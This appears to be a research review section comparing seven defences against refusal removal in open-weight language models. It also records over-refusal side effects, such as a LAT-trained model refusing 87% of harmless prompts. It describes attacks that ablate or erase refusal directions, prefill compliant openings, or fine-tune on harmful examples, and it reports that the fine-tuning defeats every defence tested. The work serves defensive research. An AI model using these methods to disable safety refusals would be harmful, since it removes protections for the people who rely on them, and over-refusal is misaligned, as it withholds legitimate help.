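Most studies test a new defence on a few models against one way of removing refusal. Brugere and colleagues compared seven defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, training each defence three times per model. Four of their five attacks edit the weights: ordinary ablation, Marshall and colleagues' corrected version of it, a method that erases several directions, and an automated search for the most effective edit. The fifth starts the model's reply with a compliant opening.

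The comparison included three defences besides LAT, ART and ReFAT. AMRA disguises the refusal signal and adjusts the parts of the model that read it. Representation rerouting (RR) trains a model to disrupt its own activations when it processes harmful content, and Booster protects against harmful fine-tuning.

A model can score well on harm because it no longer works, so the researchers combined several measurements:

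composite = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU after / MMLU before)

Coherence is the share of well-formed replies, and directness is the share that address the question. Over-refusal is measured on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. For INSEP on Qwen2.5 7B, average harm was 0.075, the lowest of the three behaviour scores was 0.936, and MMLU did not fall, so the composite is (1 − 0.075) × 0.936 × 1 ≈ 0.87.

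The table averages the results over the eight models, except for AMRA, which has results for only seven. The last column gives the lowest score any model got for coherence, directness or harmless prompts answered.

| Defence | Average harm | Composite, average attack | Composite, strongest attack | Worst behaviour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| RR | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
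| ART | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| LAT | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Booster | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| ReFAT | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| AMRA | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

INSEP had the best composite score on every model when the researchers averaged over attacks, and on every model except Mistral 7B when they counted only the strongest attack. Every other defence scored below the undefended model at least once. ReFAT scored below it on average, although this may be partly because ReFAT is difficult to reproduce.

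Some low harm scores came from damaged models. AMRA reduced harm to 0.007 in Gemma-2 2B, but only 17% of the replies addressed the question. LAT reduced it to 0.003 in Llama-3.2 1B, which then refused 87% of the harmless test prompts. In the same Llama model, ART often answered harmful requests by claiming not to understand them. Brugere and colleagues found 163 such replies to 500 harmful prompts and asked the model to continue them. None of the continuations were harmful, though claiming not to understand is also what one would expect from a damaged model.

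INSEP's side effects were smaller but varied by model. In Qwen2.5 7B, the MMLU score did not change, and refusals of harmless prompts rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. The INSEP version of Microsoft's Phi-4 refused about 22% of the harmless prompts, while no undefended model in the comparison refused more than about 10%.

INSEP's lead over competing methods narrowed on Qwen2.5 7B when those methods were tuned. The main comparison used their published default settings. When Brugere and colleagues tried 100 configurations of each of five defences on this model, the best composite score rose from 0.46 to 0.76 for RR, from 0.42 to 0.74 for AMRA and from 0.61 to 0.73 for ART. INSEP still scored higher with its default settings, at 0.86. The search covered only one model, and each result comes from a single training run.

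### Calculating the direction again

Brugere and colleagues object that earlier defences leave harmful and harmless prompts far apart and only train refusal to survive the loss of one estimated direction. An attacker can calculate a new direction from the retrained model, using different prompts or a different part of its processing. The attacks in their tests calculated a new direction from each retrained model. After ordinary ablation, average harm was 0.64 with ReFAT, 0.44 with LAT and 0.37 with ART, compared with 0.46 with no defence and 0.08 with INSEP.

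These results support the objection, but it doesn't apply equally to every defence. ART recalculates the direction at each training step, and fail-closed training searches for a new one in each round, so both train against a changing target. ART still left more than four times as much harm as INSEP. The comparison did not include fail-closed training or extended refusals, and testing all three on the same models would be more informative than their separate results.

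The objection also applies to INSEP to some extent. Erasing several directions was the strongest attack on it for four of the eight models, probably because the training reduces separation along only one direction at a time. In Llama-3.2 1B, an attacker who also searched for the best prompt position from which to calculate the direction raised INSEP's worst harm score to 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the undefended model. Training INSEP at several of those positions reduced the score to 0.13 but took more than three times as many training steps.

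Brugere and colleagues used similar prompts to train INSEP and to attack it, which could favour the defence. When they instead calculated the direction in Llama-3.2 1B from a separate collection of prompts, harm was still only 0.03. They did not test an attacker who uses numerical optimisation to find a direction in the defended model. This gap is important because optimised directions have already disabled refusal in models where the difference-in-means direction was only one of several that mattered.

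### Fine-tuning the retrained models

The main INSEP comparison leaves out attacks that fine-tune a model on harmful examples. Brugere and colleagues treat them as a separate threat and report only a small test on Llama-3.2 1B. After a short fine-tuning run, the harm score was 0.73 for the undefended model and between 0.71 and 0.79 for the seven defences. INSEP scored 0.72, so it gave essentially no protection against fine-tuning.

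Kuo and colleagues found the same for ART in Llama-3.1 8B, where attack success after fine-tuning was 76.8% with the defence and 76.6% without it. TAR, which is designed for this threat, reduced it to 50.4%, and TAR with ART reduced it to 43.0%. After removal of the refusal direction, attack success was still 67.0% with the combined defence. In a separate test on the same model, TAR lowered the MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%.

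Kuo and colleagues argue that such defences suppress harmful replies but leave the harmful knowledge from pretraining in place, so an attacker only has to bring it out. The results in this section are consistent with that argument. Different training can stop the low-compute weight edit from working, so part of the weakness does come from how developers teach refusal. But an attacker with enough compute for a short training run can still teach the model to answer, whichever of these defences its developer used.
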